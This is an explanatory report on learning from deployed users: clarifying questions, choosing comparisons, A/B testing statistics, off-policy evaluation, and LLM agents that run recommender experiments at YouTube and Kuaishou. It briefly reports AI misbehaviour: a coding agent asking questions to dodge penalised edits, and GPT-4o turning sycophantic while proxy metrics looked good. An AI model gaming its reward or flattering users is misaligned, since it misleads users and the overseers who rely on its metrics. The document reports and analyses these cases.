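Wu and colleagues also gave the trained model, CollabLLM, questions about short texts, some of them ambiguous, and counted how often it asked for clarification. It did so for 53% of the ambiguous questions and 28% of the clear ones, compared with 15% and 4% for GPT-4o. If needless questions and missed ambiguities are equally bad, CollabLLM makes the right choice more often than GPT-4o only when more than about 38% of requests are ambiguous. GPT-4o's lower rate of asking would be better for a product whose users mostly make clear requests.

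A model can also learn to ask questions for the wrong reason. Cursor's coding agent, for example, asked clarifying questions to put off risky edits that might have led to a penalty.

### Choosing which replies to compare

A side-by-side choice between two replies is also a question. The model can write many replies to the same request, so it has to select which two to show.

Suppose a system has ten reward models, each trained slightly differently, and each predicts how likely the user is to prefer the reply on the left. For one pair of replies, all ten predict 50%, perhaps because the replies are nearly identical. The user's choice is as unpredictable as possible, but it can't show which reward model is right. For another pair, five predict 90% and five predict 10%. The choice is just as unpredictable, but it favours one half of the reward models over the other and yields 0.53 bits of information,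 as in the question about reply length. The most informative pairs are therefore those on which the reward models make confident but conflicting predictions.

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) tested such strategies in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*. They estimated uncertainty with an epistemic neural network, which can produce many reward functions that are plausible given the data so far. Their system used these estimates to choose pairs of replies, received a preference for each pair and updated its reward model. It needed far fewer comparisons than a system that ignored uncertainty when choosing pairs. The preferences came from a simulator built on another language model, so the experiment didn't test how the method handles answers from tired or careless people.

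Their best method, double Thompson sampling, draws two plausible reward functions at random and shows the user the reply that scores highest under each, rather than looking for the most informative pair. Comparing two terrible recipes may reveal a lot about the user's taste, but the assistant would never recommend either. The method compares only replies that might be the best, so its questions focus on differences that could affect what the assistant does.

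### Choosing which live cases to label

A company with millions of users can also look for informative cases in its traffic and have someone else label them. *SERM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system on a large search platform. Several of the researchers work at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. The model rates how well a document matches a search query, and it struggles with new expressions. For example, people used "remember me pets" to commemorate pets that had died, but the search engine took the phrase to be about pets coming home.

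Every two weeks the system gathers about 700,000 pairs of queries and documents, using four signals to find those the model probably gets wrong:

- A user clicked on a document or stayed for more than five seconds, although the model had rated it a poor match.
- A separate model predicts such a click, which helps with rare queries that have few real ones.
- The model gives conflicting ratings when it rates the same pair several times.
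- The model spreads its probability over several ratings, so that their entropy is high.

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro then label each pair, and the system keeps only the labels they agree on. Users supply some of the signals, but the system never asks them a question.

Wang, Li and colleagues removed one part of the system at a time and measured the quality of the top four results on a scale where 100 is a perfect ranking. For English, German and Dutch, the full system scored 87.71, up from 86.68 before it learned from live queries. Removing any one of the four signals lowered the score to between 86.93 and 87.17. When the model labelled the same selected pairs itself, the score was 86.72, almost no improvement. With GPT-4o as the only labeller, the score was 86.48, lower than before the system learned from live queries.

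Good labels therefore seem to matter at least as much as clever selection. The experiments don't include the simplest check on the selection, labeling an equal number of randomly chosen pairs. The agreement rule may also reduce the benefit of selection, since a new expression that confuses the search model could easily make GPT-4o and Gemini disagree too, and the system would then discard it.

Continued mining helped the model keep up with new queries. Performance on the original test set stopped improving after about three rounds, but on a set that included queries from the latest month, the score for the top result in the same three languages rose from 75.43 after round three to 76.67 after round five.

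In an online test with about 70 million users in each group, a small model trained to imitate the improved one reduced negative feedback by 1.2% and search rewording by 0.08%. The share of users who returned within 14 days rose by 0.036%, which the researchers consider meaningful at that scale. The test covered the whole system, including the better labels, so it doesn't measure how much the selection contributed.

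### When to ask

When a model asks can matter as much as what it asks. *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes an early example, a "self-feeding chatbot" that estimated from the conversation how satisfied the other person was. When the person seemed satisfied, the chatbot treated their messages as examples to imitate. When they seemed dissatisfied, it asked what it should have said and later trained on the answer. This improved its small talk in conversations with paid workers.

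Asking only when something seems wrong avoids bothering satisfied users, and a person who has just had a bad reply probably knows what was wrong with it. But the question comes too late to prevent that reply. Dissatisfaction is also a poor guide to when a question is worth asking. If a user is annoyed because the app is slow, asking what the chatbot should have said won't help. And a user who believes a confident but false answer will seem satisfied, so the chatbot will never ask about it.

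Gwern proposes a different schedule for the single-owner model, with questions "front-loaded and declining" until the model asks only a few hard ones a day. The goal is "zero wasted interruptions", which still allows useful ones. Several copies of the model, each trained a little differently, would estimate its uncertainty about each action. The model would train on the owner's answers so that it never has to ask the same thing twice.

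The cooking assistant example supports this schedule. Suppose asking a new user a question loses 2 points, and knowing the answer gains 0.4 points per recipe. Asking isn't worthwhile for one recipe, but if the assistant remembers the answer, the total gain exceeds the loss from the sixth recipe on. The earlier the assistant asks, the more replies benefit. Once the user has answered "short", the assistant is 90% sure that they prefer short replies. A second answer of "long" would only bring it back to 50%, which is no reason to switch to long replies, so asking again has no benefit.

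Two more questions would be useful together, because a majority of three answers is right about 97% of the time. But under this rule the assistant would never ask them, because it judges each question separately. The schedule also works only if the user's wishes stay the same. If someone has a baby and suddenly wants quick recipes, an assistant that has stopped asking may keep confidently suggesting the wrong ones.

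Gwern uses a prompt that has a model brainstorm many questions, write several possible answers to each and pick the most interesting question. Gwern likes the results and observes that the model finds questions whose answers are hard to predict. The same criterion led to the question about ice cream, which is a reason for caution. Another is the version of BED-LLM in which GPT-4o relied on its own judgement, although an interview about somebody's beliefs is very different from a guessing game. Gwern suggests measuring a question afterwards by how much the answer changes the model's written profile of its owner. This is still a proposal, and no experiment shows how quickly the questions would get worse.

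### Answers that mislead

Even a well-timed question can produce a misleading answer. "Would you like shorter replies?" encourages people to say yes. Suppose 95% of people who want short replies say yes, but so do 60% of those who want long ones, because they are being agreeable or assume the assistant has a good reason to ask. If the two preferences are equally common, the answer provides 0.14 bits of information, compared with 0.53 bits if answers were 90% reliable. A yes should raise the probability that the user wants short replies from 50% to only 61%, but an assistant that still treats answers as 90% reliable will raise it to 90%.

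Choosing questions by expected information gain doesn't correct for people's tendency to agree, because the model calculates the gain from its own assumptions about how people answer. Testing the questions on a simulated user probably won't reveal the problem either if the simulated user lacks that tendency. The company could ask a randomly chosen half of its users whether they want shorter replies and the other half whether they want longer ones. If most people in both groups say yes, the wording is influencing the answers.

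Users who don't know what they want are harder to help. Wu and colleagues note that people often begin a conversation with only a vague idea of their needs, and one participant in their study praised CollabLLM for "making you think of things you never thought of". This is useful to someone writing a personal essay, but the theory assumes that the user's wish already exists and that the answer reveals it. If the question helped to create the wish, a different question might have created another, and the assistant will record either one with the same confidence.

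People who can't say how long they like their recipes to be may still be able to choose between a short one and a long one, because seeing both makes the choice concrete. But they have to choose before they have cooked either. The assistant could treat the choice as provisional and check again after a few meals, although this would interrupt them again.

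## Running controlled experiments on live users

An A/B test measures how people react to recipes of different lengths without asking them questions, so it works even for people who can't say what length they prefer.

### Why logs mislead

Suppose the cooking assistant lets users choose between a quick model and a thorough one. Of 1,000 experienced cooks, 900 choose the quick model. Of 1,000 beginners, 900 choose the thorough one. The thorough model satisfies a larger share of both groups, with 85% of experienced cooks satisfied, compared with 80% for the quick model, and 50% of beginners, compared with 40%. But the log shows 76% of users satisfied with the quick model and only 53.5% with the thorough one, because most people who chose the quick model were experienced cooks, who are easier to satisfy with either model.

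*The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) analyses this problem for language models. A reader who likes concise prose may pick a model known for it and also rate that model generously. In coding, a project's difficulty can affect both which assistant a programmer opens and whether its code works. If the company knew which users were beginners, it could compare the two models separately among beginners and among experienced users. But no log records everything that influences both the choice and the rating, such as how patient a user is that evening. Collecting more of the same data makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove this bias.

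If the company instead assigns each user to a model by coin flip, each model gets about half the beginners and half the experienced cooks. The quick model then satisfies 60% of its users and the thorough one 67.5%. The coin flips also divide patient and impatient people about evenly, even though nobody has measured their patience.

### Messages, conversations or users

The company could flip the coin for every message, for every conversation, or once for each user.

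Choosing randomly between a short and a long reply for every message produces the most data. But in a conversation with ten replies, about five will be short and five long, so nobody experiences an assistant that always writes short ones. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) explains that such a test measures the effect of alternative messages only at the points where the researcher intervenes, given the conversations that led up to them. A company can use it to find out whether an apology after a mistake keeps people talking, but not what would happen if every reply were short.

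*How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) describes how researchers tested designs for software agents by randomly assigning a version to each conversation. They ran each comparison for two to three weeks and collected at least 150 ratings per version. A conversation kept its version if the user came back to it, but the same user could meet several versions in different conversations. One advantage is that harsh and generous raters each rate both versions. The method works well as long as nothing carries over from one conversation to the next.

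Memory usually breaks that condition. Suppose the long-reply version of the cooking assistant asks about allergies and saves a note that the user can't eat nuts. The next day the coin gives the same user the short-reply version, which reads the note and leaves out the nuts. The short-reply version benefits from a question that only the other version asks, so the test underestimates the difference between them. The company could keep separate notes for each version, but users would have to repeat themselves, and they would still remember their experience with the other version. Somebody who got a terrible recipe from one version may ask the other fewer questions.

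A company whose product has memory usually has to keep each user on one version for the whole test. It can do this with a hash function, which turns the user's account number and the name of the test into a number that looks random but never changes. If the numbers run from 0 to 99, users with a number below 50 get the new version. Even then, the groups can affect each other if the company trains both versions on everybody's data.

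*Building a User Foundation Model for the Open Web* (2026) describes an advertising system that used this method. People who had opted out of tracking had no lasting identifier, so the system had to randomise each of their requests separately. An assistant that people can use without an account has the same problem, although a family that shares an account will get the same version.

### What to measure, and for how long

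GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, suggests edits while a programmer types. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes how Microsoft's engineers tested a single model meant to replace the three that had been producing these suggestions. For each test, they randomly selected a small share of eligible users and split them equally between the versions.

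Before each test, the engineers specified which measures the change was supposed to improve. The main one is called the primary metric, and naming it in advance prevents staff from picking whichever number happened to go up. In the first phase, one target was to shorten the time until a suggestion appeared. A model can become faster by suggesting less useful code, so the engineers also used guardrail metrics, which are measures that an experiment must not worsen. These included how many suggestions each user accepted and dismissed, and how many accepted characters were still in the code after 30 seconds and after five minutes.

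The table shows some results from two later tests that both used a pair of models as the old version. Each figure is the change relative to that pair, with the margin of a 95% confidence interval.

| Metric | New model alone | New model with changes to the editor |
|---|---|---|
| Time until a suggestion appears | −10.8% ± 1.6 | −11.0% ± 1.1 |
| Accepted suggestions | +2.9% ± 7.5 | +4.4% ± 7.4 |
| Dismissed suggestions | +12.2% ± 12.2 | −10.1% ± 9.9 |
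| Characters kept after five minutes | −11.6% ± 7.8 | −2.4% ± 6.0 |

The new model was clearly faster, but users dismissed more of its suggestions and kept less of its code. The version that Microsoft deployed also changed how the editor shows suggestions. One change stopped ignored suggestions from reappearing in a different form. In a separate test with the same model in both groups, this change alone cut dismissals by 22.4%. A company that changes the model and the product together can easily credit the model with an improvement that came from the product change.

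Most of the Copilot tests ran for at least seven days, some ran for 14, and the shortest ran for five. People code differently at weekends, so a test should usually cover whole weeks.

Analysts first check the group sizes. Suppose 100,000 people enter an equal split and the company has data on 50,600 in the old group and 49,400 in the new one. Chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 7,000 tests. The new version might be crashing on old phones before it records anything, which would make its users look happier than they should because the people with crashing phones are missing from the data. The Copilot engineers found no such mismatch in their tests. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) also compared its groups on data from before the experiment and found no material differences.

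The more metrics an analyst compares, the more likely it is that one will change by luck. With 12 unrelated metrics and no real effects, there is a 46% chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5% level. Microsoft's engineers reported 12 metrics in their final test. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of metrics, which lowers it to about 0.004 here. The improvement in speed meets that threshold, but the engineers acknowledge that the fall in dismissals doesn't. Its p-value (the chance of a difference at least that large if the versions were really equal) was 0.045.

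Guardrails have the opposite problem, because a company that accepts any version without a significant loss can pass the test by including fewer people. In the final test, the change in characters kept after five minutes was not significant, but the confidence interval ran from a loss of 8.4% to a gain of 3.6%. The engineers say they also look at the width of the intervals and delay deployment when the results are too uncertain. A stricter approach would be to decide beforehand what loss is tolerable and continue the test until the interval excludes anything worse.

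### How many users a test needs

A common rule for the number of observations needed in each group is n ≈ 16σ²/δ², where σ² is the variance of the metric (how much it varies between observations) and δ is the smallest difference the company wants to detect.

The 16 comes from two conventions. The test should find a difference in only 5% of cases where none exists, and it should find a real difference of size δ in 80% of cases. For both to hold, δ must be about 2.8 times the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the measured difference. With n observations in each group, the standard error is √(2σ²/n). Solving δ = 2.8√(2σ²/n) for n gives 15.7σ²/δ², which rounds up to 16σ²/δ².

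Suppose users accept 25% of a code editor's suggestions and the company wants to detect a relative gain of 1%, to 25.25%. The difference δ is then 0.0025. A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has variance p(1 − p), here 0.1875, so the rule gives 16 × 0.1875 / 0.0025² = 480,000 observations per group. Detecting a relative gain of 10% would take only 4,800 per group, because a difference ten times as large needs a hundredth of the data.

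The rule counts independent observations, and 100 suggestions to each of 4,800 users provide fewer than 480,000 of them. Some programmers accept nearly every suggestion and others almost none, so after a few dozen suggestions to the same person, further ones mostly confirm that person's habits. If each user sees m suggestions and the correlation between two outcomes from the same user is ρ, the company needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many suggestions. With m = 100 and a modest correlation of 0.1, that factor is 10.9, so each group needs about 5.2 million suggestions, from roughly 52,000 users instead of 4,800.

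An analyst who treated every suggestion in this example as independent would underestimate the standard error by a factor of 3.3. Even if the two versions were identical, the analyst would find a statistically significant difference in about 55% of tests.

The usual remedy is to calculate one average per user and compare those averages, as Microsoft did for nearly all the Copilot metrics. The n in the rule is then the number of users. A few people who accept enormous amounts of code can still make the variance very large, so the engineers capped each user's total kept characters at 35,000.

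Small tests also tend to overestimate effects. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a test of a support assistant on groups of 1,328 and 1,346 users. The rate at which users solved their own problems rose by 5.1 percentage points (confidence interval −2 to +12). By the rule above, a test that imprecise can reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more. When the company gave the new version to more users, the gain was smaller. The researchers had sensibly treated the early figure as only a hint, but a team under pressure to launch might have relied on it.

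### Looking at the results early

Staff rarely wait two weeks to look at the results. If they look once, at the end, a change with no effect has a 5% chance of appearing significant. If they look five times at equal intervals and stop as soon as the result is significant, the chance is about 14%. With ten looks it is 19%, and with twenty it is 25%. The chance rises because the measured difference fluctuates as data arrive, and each look may come when it happens to be large enough to appear significant.

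Sequential tests correct for repeated looks at the data by requiring stronger evidence at each look. For five planned looks, Pocock's method requires a p-value below 0.016 every time, which keeps the overall risk of a false positive at 5%. If the test runs to the end, it needs about 23% more users than a test with a single look. The O'Brien–Fleming method needs only about 3% more, but it makes early stopping much harder because the p-value must be below 0.00001 at the first of the five looks. The threshold rises to 0.041 by the last.

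Other methods allow staff to check the results whenever they want. Imagine a gambler who starts with £1 and bets against the claim that the two versions are equal. If the claim is true and the odds are fair, the chance that the gambler will ever have £20 is at most 1 in 20. Staff can score a test in the same way and declare a difference when the score reaches 20, however often they have looked. Such a test usually needs more data than one with a fixed end.

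These thresholds protect against launching something useless. A company needs less evidence to stop a version that seems to be harming people, since a false alarm usually wastes only some time.

Even a correct early result may not last. Users often try something because it is new, or do worse for a while because it disrupts their habits. Suppose an update to the code editor raises the acceptance rate from 25% to 28% in the first week, but it returns to 25% by the fourth. A one-week test would show a three-point gain, and including more users would make that estimate more precise without revealing that the gain fades.

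To detect such novelty effects, the company can plot the difference between the groups against the number of days each user has had the new version. It can also look separately at people who joined during the test and never used the old one. To detect slower changes, it can keep a holdback group of users who stay on the old version long after everyone else has switched, though these users miss any improvements.

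### Moving traffic during the test

An A/B test with an equal split keeps giving half its users the worse version until it ends. A bandit algorithm gives fewer people that version as evidence accumulates. A well-known example is Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933. Dwaracherla and colleagues' method for choosing which replies to compare is also based on it.

Suppose users have accepted 30 of 100 suggestions from version A and 36 of 100 from version B. For each version, the algorithm keeps a probability distribution over its true acceptance rate. If every rate from 0% to 100% was equally plausible at the start, the distributions are now Beta(31, 71) for A and Beta(37, 65) for B, where the two numbers are acceptances plus one and refusals plus one. A's true rate probably lies between 26% and 35%, and B's between 32% and 41%. For the next user, the algorithm draws one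 rate at random from each distribution, shows the version with the higher draw, and updates that version's distribution with the outcome.

Given these data, B has about an 82% chance of being the better version, so its draw is higher about 82% of the time and it gets that share of the traffic. As more outcomes arrive, the distributions narrow and the better version's share approaches 100%.

A conventional test of the same 200 outcomes gives a p-value of 0.37, so the evidence is far too weak to conclude that B is better. This is compatible with the algorithm's result, because the algorithm only has to choose what to show next, and B is the better guess.

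Showing more users the version that looks better makes the estimate of the difference between the versions less precise. Suppose the true acceptance rates are 30% for A and 36% for B, and another 1,000 users arrive. An equal split would lose 30 acceptances compared with giving everybody B, while a fixed split of 82% to B and 18% to A would lose only about 11. But the standard error of the measured difference would be 3.8 points instead of 3.0, because so few people would see A. The uneven split would need about 1,640 users to match the precision of the equal one. A bandit algorithm keeps moving users away from A, so its estimate of A improves even more slowly.

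Changing the split can also distort the averages. Suppose A and B are identical, and users accept 20% of suggestions on weekdays and 40% at weekends. The algorithm gives B to half of 1,000 weekday users and then to 90% of 1,000 weekend users. The overall acceptance rate is 33% for B and 23% for A, because most of B's users came at the weekend.

A bandit algorithm works best when there are many options, the outcome arrives quickly and the choice will soon be out of date, as when choosing among twenty holiday greetings. It is less suited to testing a new model, because the company needs to know how much better the model is and whether it worsens any guardrail metric. Users' decisions to stay or leave also come too late for the algorithm to use them in directing traffic.

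### Testing a policy that nobody has used

If the company recorded the probability with which the algorithm assigned each version, it can correct the weekend distortion by dividing each outcome by that probability. The weekend users who got A had a 10% chance of getting it, so each counts ten times. Each weekend user who got B counts 1.11 times, and each weekday user counts twice. Both versions then have the correct acceptance rate of 30%.

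A company can use the same method to estimate how well a new policy would do before anyone uses it. Let μ(a|x) be the recorded probability that the old policy chose response *a* in situation *x*, and let π(a|x) be the probability under the new policy. If rᵢ is the outcome of the i-th of n logged cases, the estimate is (1/n) Σ rᵢ π(aᵢ|xᵢ)/μ(aᵢ|xᵢ).

Suppose the cooking assistant chose short replies with a probability of 0.8 for everybody, and the log covers 500 people on phones and 500 on laptops. The company is considering a policy that always gives short replies on phones and long ones on laptops. In the log, 400 phone users got short replies and 240 of them saved the recipe, while 100 laptop users got long replies and 60 saved it. The outcomes for these phone users get a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, and those for these laptop users get 1/0.2 = 5. All other outcomes get 0 because the new policy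 would never give those replies. The estimated save rate under the new policy is (240 × 1.25 + 60 × 5)/1,000 = 60%, compared with 45% in the log.

Half of that estimate comes from 60 people who each count five times. If the old policy had chosen long replies only 1% of the time, about five laptop users would have represented all 500, and one of them changing their mind would have moved the estimate by 10 points. If it had never chosen long replies, the log would contain no long replies to reweight. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) therefore considers how to choose the old policy's probabilities in advance, with later estimates in mind. For the cooking assistant, that could mean giving a few people long replies even when short ones look better.

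Reweighting fails much more badly for whole replies written by a language model. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments the model writes one at a time, so the reply's weight is the product of its tokens' weights. *VESPO* (2026) points out that the variance of such weights grows exponentially with the length of the reply. Suppose the two policies are so similar that each token's squared weight averages 1.05. Over 200 tokens, the average squared weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. A million logged replies would then be about as informative as 58 fresh ones from the new policy.

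Real differences can be far larger. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) compared a model's policies on its first and second turns at competition maths problems. The logarithm of the weight for a whole answer averaged 142, equivalent to a weight above 10⁶¹. The paper concluded that reweighting whole answers was infeasible.

The method remains practical when the policy chooses from a short list. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) applies it to a health coach's choice of tool and conversational style at each turn, and at most 0.29% of the weights exceeded a cap of 50. But the researchers had to estimate the old policy's probabilities from the log. If a factor they left out influenced both the coach's choices and the users' ratings, the estimates would have the same bias as any other comparison of logs.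 They also don't claim that the method measures a policy's value over a whole course of coaching.

A company can also have a new model write fresh replies to old questions and have another model score them. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) warns that the scoring model can reverse the ranking of two models if its errors favour one of them, for example by overrating sycophantic replies. Jin and Syrgkanis instead get their scoring rule from a small randomised experiment. They prove that this experiment and the fresh replies are enough to compare models fairly. They use the large log only to make the estimates more precise. Their proof covers single replies from a model without memory. In longer conversations, each reply affects what the user writes next, so old questions can't show what users would have written to a different model.

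### A test on people looking for homes

*LLM-Based Re-Ranking for Real Estate Search* (Ntimane, Cunha et al., 2026) reports a live test at QuintoAndar, a housing marketplace in Latin America. QuintoAndar's assistant, Concierge, turns a request such as "a quiet flat near the metro" into search filters, retrieves matching homes and shows the top five. In the new version, a language model scored each home from 0 to 1 for how well it suited the request, and the assistant showed the five highest-scoring homes.

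From April 7 to May 8, 2026, QuintoAndar randomly assigned half the users to the new ranking and half to the old one. The test produced more than 200,000 recommendation records. The new ranking raised the click-through rate by 5.3% in relative terms and visits scheduled through the assistant by 4.8%, and both results were statistically significant. The new version took 4.2 seconds longer to respond on average, and the cost of running the models rose by about 7%.

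The rise in visits matters more than the rise in clicks, because people may click on a listing just for an attractive photo but visit only homes they might want. These gains came despite the longer wait, so a faster version of the ranking might do better. The new ranking led on clicks throughout the month, so the gain in clicks is unlikely to be a brief novelty effect.

The precision of these figures is harder to judge because Ntimane and colleagues give no confidence intervals, baseline rates or number of users. By the sample-size rule, 100,000 independent recommendations per group would be enough to reliably detect the rise in clicks if users clicked on at least 5.4% of them. Detecting the rise in visits as reliably would require at least 6.5% of recommendations to lead to a visit. Visits are rarer than clicks, and many recommendations probably went to the same people, so the figure for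 visits is less certain.

The groups may also have affected each other, because each home is available only once. If people with the new ranking found the best homes first, people with the old ranking had fewer good ones left to visit. The test would then overstate the benefit of giving everybody the new ranking.

Ntimane and colleagues also had a language model compare the old and new rankings for 3,944 recommendations, and it preferred the new one in 95% of cases. This is consistent with the small rise in clicks, because the judge counted every improvement equally, however slight, and many users would presumably have clicked on the same flat in either order. A company that relied on the judge alone would not have known how little users' behaviour would change.

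### How OpenAI uses A/B tests

OpenAI runs small A/B tests once it believes that a model is an improvement and has run its safety checks. It compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies, and patterns of use. These are proxy metrics, measurable substitutes for the outcome that matters. In the GPT‑4o release, they looked good while the model was becoming sycophantic, and OpenAI later admitted that the tests lacked the right signals to show this. Random assignment could establish that the update caused users' approval, but users can approve of replies that don't serve them well.

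OpenAI has since promised to block launches over behavioural problems even when A/B results look good. It also proposed an "alpha" phase in which volunteers try a model before release. Volunteers may describe faults that no metric covers, although people who sign up to test chatbots are unlikely to resemble ordinary users.

In September 2025 OpenAI announced that it was buying Statsig, whose software companies use to run A/B tests and control releases. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI buys software testing startup Statsig for $1.1B* (2025) puts the price at $1.1 billion. OpenAI was already a customer, and said in *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025) that the software had played "a central role in how we ship and learn quickly". Raji, Statsig's founder, took charge of product engineering for ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

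OpenAI said at the time that Statsig would keep operating independently and serving its other customers, but that arrangement lasted less than a year. MarTech's *Amplitude and Statsig deal raises questions for customers* reports that in May 2026 the analytics company Amplitude agreed to take over Statsig's brand, customers and platform, while the team that had built the software stayed at OpenAI. OpenAI apparently wanted the team's expertise for its own products more than it wanted to sell testing software.

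## Language models that design and run the experiments

In the experiments described so far, people decided what to test. Some companies now leave much of that work to agents built on language models. The best-documented examples come from video apps, where the agents redesign the recommender, a separate model that chooses which videos each user sees.

### YouTube's two agents

YouTube trains its recommender to increase a reward based on signals such as how long people watch. The company ultimately wants long-term satisfaction, which takes days or weeks to measure. Engineers therefore keep adjusting the recommender's configuration, including the reward, so that training on the quicker signals also improves long-term satisfaction.

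*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google automated most of this work. The task is to find the configuration that, after training, produces the model with the highest long-term metric, within a limit on costs such as training. Two agents, both using Gemini 2.5 Pro, work on this and share an experiment journal, which records every configuration they have tried, its score in offline tests and any results from live users.

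The offline agent proposes changes and checks them without showing them to anybody. It runs every five minutes to suggest configurations, start training runs or score finished ones. It has three roles because a single agent with access to all the code began to hallucinate once its input reached about 400,000 tokens. One role changes the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the recommender's weights during training), another changes the recommender's architecture, and a third rewrites the reward. Each typically edits about ten lines of a thousand-line model definition.

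The agent can compare two optimisers by their loss, a measure of prediction error, but a new reward needs a different check. A reward that counts only clicks is easier to predict than one that also counts satisfaction, so it gives a lower loss without being a better goal. To write a new reward, the agent searches the user logs for patterns, such as whether people watch shared videos for longer. It then trains a recommender on that reward and measures, for example, how well the recommender's predictions match which videos people watch for a long time. The language model therefore helps to decide what the recommender optimises, although staff still set the long-term metrics.

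The online agent runs once a day and manages the live tests in five phases:

1. Selection: it ranks the configurations in the journal, using both offline scores and live results, and picks the most promising few.
2. Training: it trains the newly selected versions and checks that the training has worked.
3. Live experimentation: it assigns part of YouTube's traffic to each version.
4. Metric synthesis: it collects the results and writes them into the journal, where they inform both agents' next choices.
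5. Cleanup: it ends the tests of versions that have dropped out of the top group and frees their computing resources.

The online agent's instructions include guardrail metrics. People supply the initial research idea and review the live results at the end.

### What the YouTube agents achieved

The table shows some of the changes with their 95% confidence intervals. Wang and colleagues do not name the two metrics, but one covers all of YouTube and the other covers only the part of the site where the agents made the change.

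| Change | All of YouTube | Part of the site that changed |
|---|---|---|
| New optimiser | +0.06% (0.03 to 0.09) | +0.12% (0.05 to 0.19) |
| New architecture | +0.06% (0.02 to 0.11) | +0.14% (0.08 to 0.21) |
| Refinement of that architecture | −0.02% (−0.05 to 0.01) | +0.12% (0.05 to 0.19) |
| New reward | +0.05% (0.02 to 0.08) | +0.17% (0.13 to 0.22) |
| Tuning of the reward's settings | +0.05% (0.01 to 0.08) | +0.21% (0.13 to 0.29) |

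These effects are tiny, but large ones are rare in mature products. Over six months, the agents' improvements beat 64% of engineers' manual launches on the site-wide metric and 73% on the local one. The new reward added a signal of whether the user is actively engaging with the site. For the last row, the agent tuned four settings in two weeks, after engineers had failed for months to find values that improved both metrics. The refined architecture is less convincing because it helped its own part of the site without any visible overall gain, so it may have drawn some activity from other parts of YouTube.

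The number of experiments rose from roughly 1–10 a week to about 100. The language model's tokens cost about $20,000 over six months, far less than an engineer. That figure excludes the computing needed to train and test each version. Computing costs the same per version whether an engineer or the model proposes it, so the total grows with the number of experiments.

Wang and colleagues also tested which parts of the system mattered by removing or replacing them in the search for a better optimiser. They ran each variant six times, with 70 ideas per run, and report its loss on a standardised scale where lower is better. The full system scored −0.84 (−1.70 to −0.01). The score was 1.05 (0.94 to 1.16) without the journal's history and 0.85 (0.66 to 1.05) with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, so both the history and the stronger model clearly helped. Without the instruction telling the model that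 it is an expert engineer, the system scored −0.52 (−1.43 to 0.38). Wang and colleagues call this instruction critical, but the interval overlaps the full system's so much that the difference could easily be luck.

### Kuaishou's tree of past strategies

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company that also sells goods through its app, has built an agent that relies more on earlier experiments. *A/B Agent* (Jiang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent turns old reports into short records of what engineers changed, why, in which circumstances and with what result. It sorts these records into a tree by business area, scenario, stage of the recommendation process and objective. When staff request an improvement, the agent retrieves records from nearby branches and drafts new strategies. Other agents score the drafts, and the best one goes to a live test.

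Each round uses 10% of real traffic, with a control group of the same size. The results go into a second tree, in which each version branches off the one it modifies. The agent can then compare a version with its predecessor to see what a change did, or with its siblings to see which variant did best. It rates each version with the formula

U = Σ wⱼρⱼΔyⱼ − λ Σ wₖ max(0, −ρₖΔyₖ).

The first sum covers the core metrics, such as sales, and the second covers the guardrails. Δy is the measured change in a metric, w is the metric's importance, and ρ is a number from 0 to 1 that shrinks uncertain results. The factor λ sets how heavily guardrail losses count. Guardrail gains add nothing, because the maximum is then zero.

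Suppose every w is 1, λ is 2, and a version raises sales by 3% and lowers watch time by 1%. If ρ is 0.9 for both, the version scores 2.7 − 1.8 = 0.9. If a less precise estimate of watch time reduced its ρ to 0.3, the same measured loss would subtract only 0.6, and the version would score 2.1. The formula counts an uncertain loss as a small one, although it could just as well be a large one.

The agent's fifth version raised the value of goods sold by 4.829% (2.38 to 7.27). An expert who tuned the same system by hand raised it by 2.679% (−0.22 to 5.58). The agent took eight days and five rounds, and the expert took 14 days and ten rounds. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the agent did better, but the intervals overlap widely. If the two results are independent, the 2.15-percentage-point difference has a p-value of about 0.27.

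They also report gains on all four guardrail metrics, but all four intervals include zero. Sales through live streams, for instance, may have changed by anything from −0.43% to +2.05%. Each of the agent's rounds took only one or two days, too short to cover a full week or show whether the effect lasts.

People have a narrow role in this system. Human reviewers can block a strategy before it goes live if it endangers the platform, but they do not edit strategies or judge whether they are beneficial.

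### From 374 ideas to ten launches

*AgentX* (2026) describes a second Kuaishou system, which also writes the code. One agent proposes experiments, another turns them into production code, and a third runs the A/B tests and returns a verdict of keep, extend or discard. A keep verdict requires a statistically significant gain that meets a minimum size and no unacceptable harm to guardrail metrics. Severe harm blocks a launch, but changes that cause moderate harm go to human reviewers, who can approve them if the benefit is large enough.

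In three weeks, three instances of the system generated 374 ideas. Of these, 106 passed review, 100 reached live tests and 10 qualified for launch. The reason for 65% of rejections was that the setting an idea needed was unavailable, usually because another experiment was using it. About 2.7% of the system's ideas ended in a launch, compared with 5.1% of engineers' ideas. But each instance produced more launches than an engineer because it ran about 12 experiments at a time, while an engineer ran 1.5.

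In one example, the agents first boosted every video that people tended to share, save or replay, and total watch time rose by an unreliable 0.021%. The evaluation agent's hypothesis was that the boost also favoured bait, so the next version boosted only videos above a threshold, varied the boost with how active the user was, and started from a different base score. Watch time rose by 0.071%. Because the agents changed all three things at once, the test can't show which of them helped or whether the hypothesis about bait was correct.

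### How well language models explore

Running many experiments is useful only if they cover different possibilities. An agent has to balance exploitation (further work on what already looks good) against exploration (trying options it knows little about).

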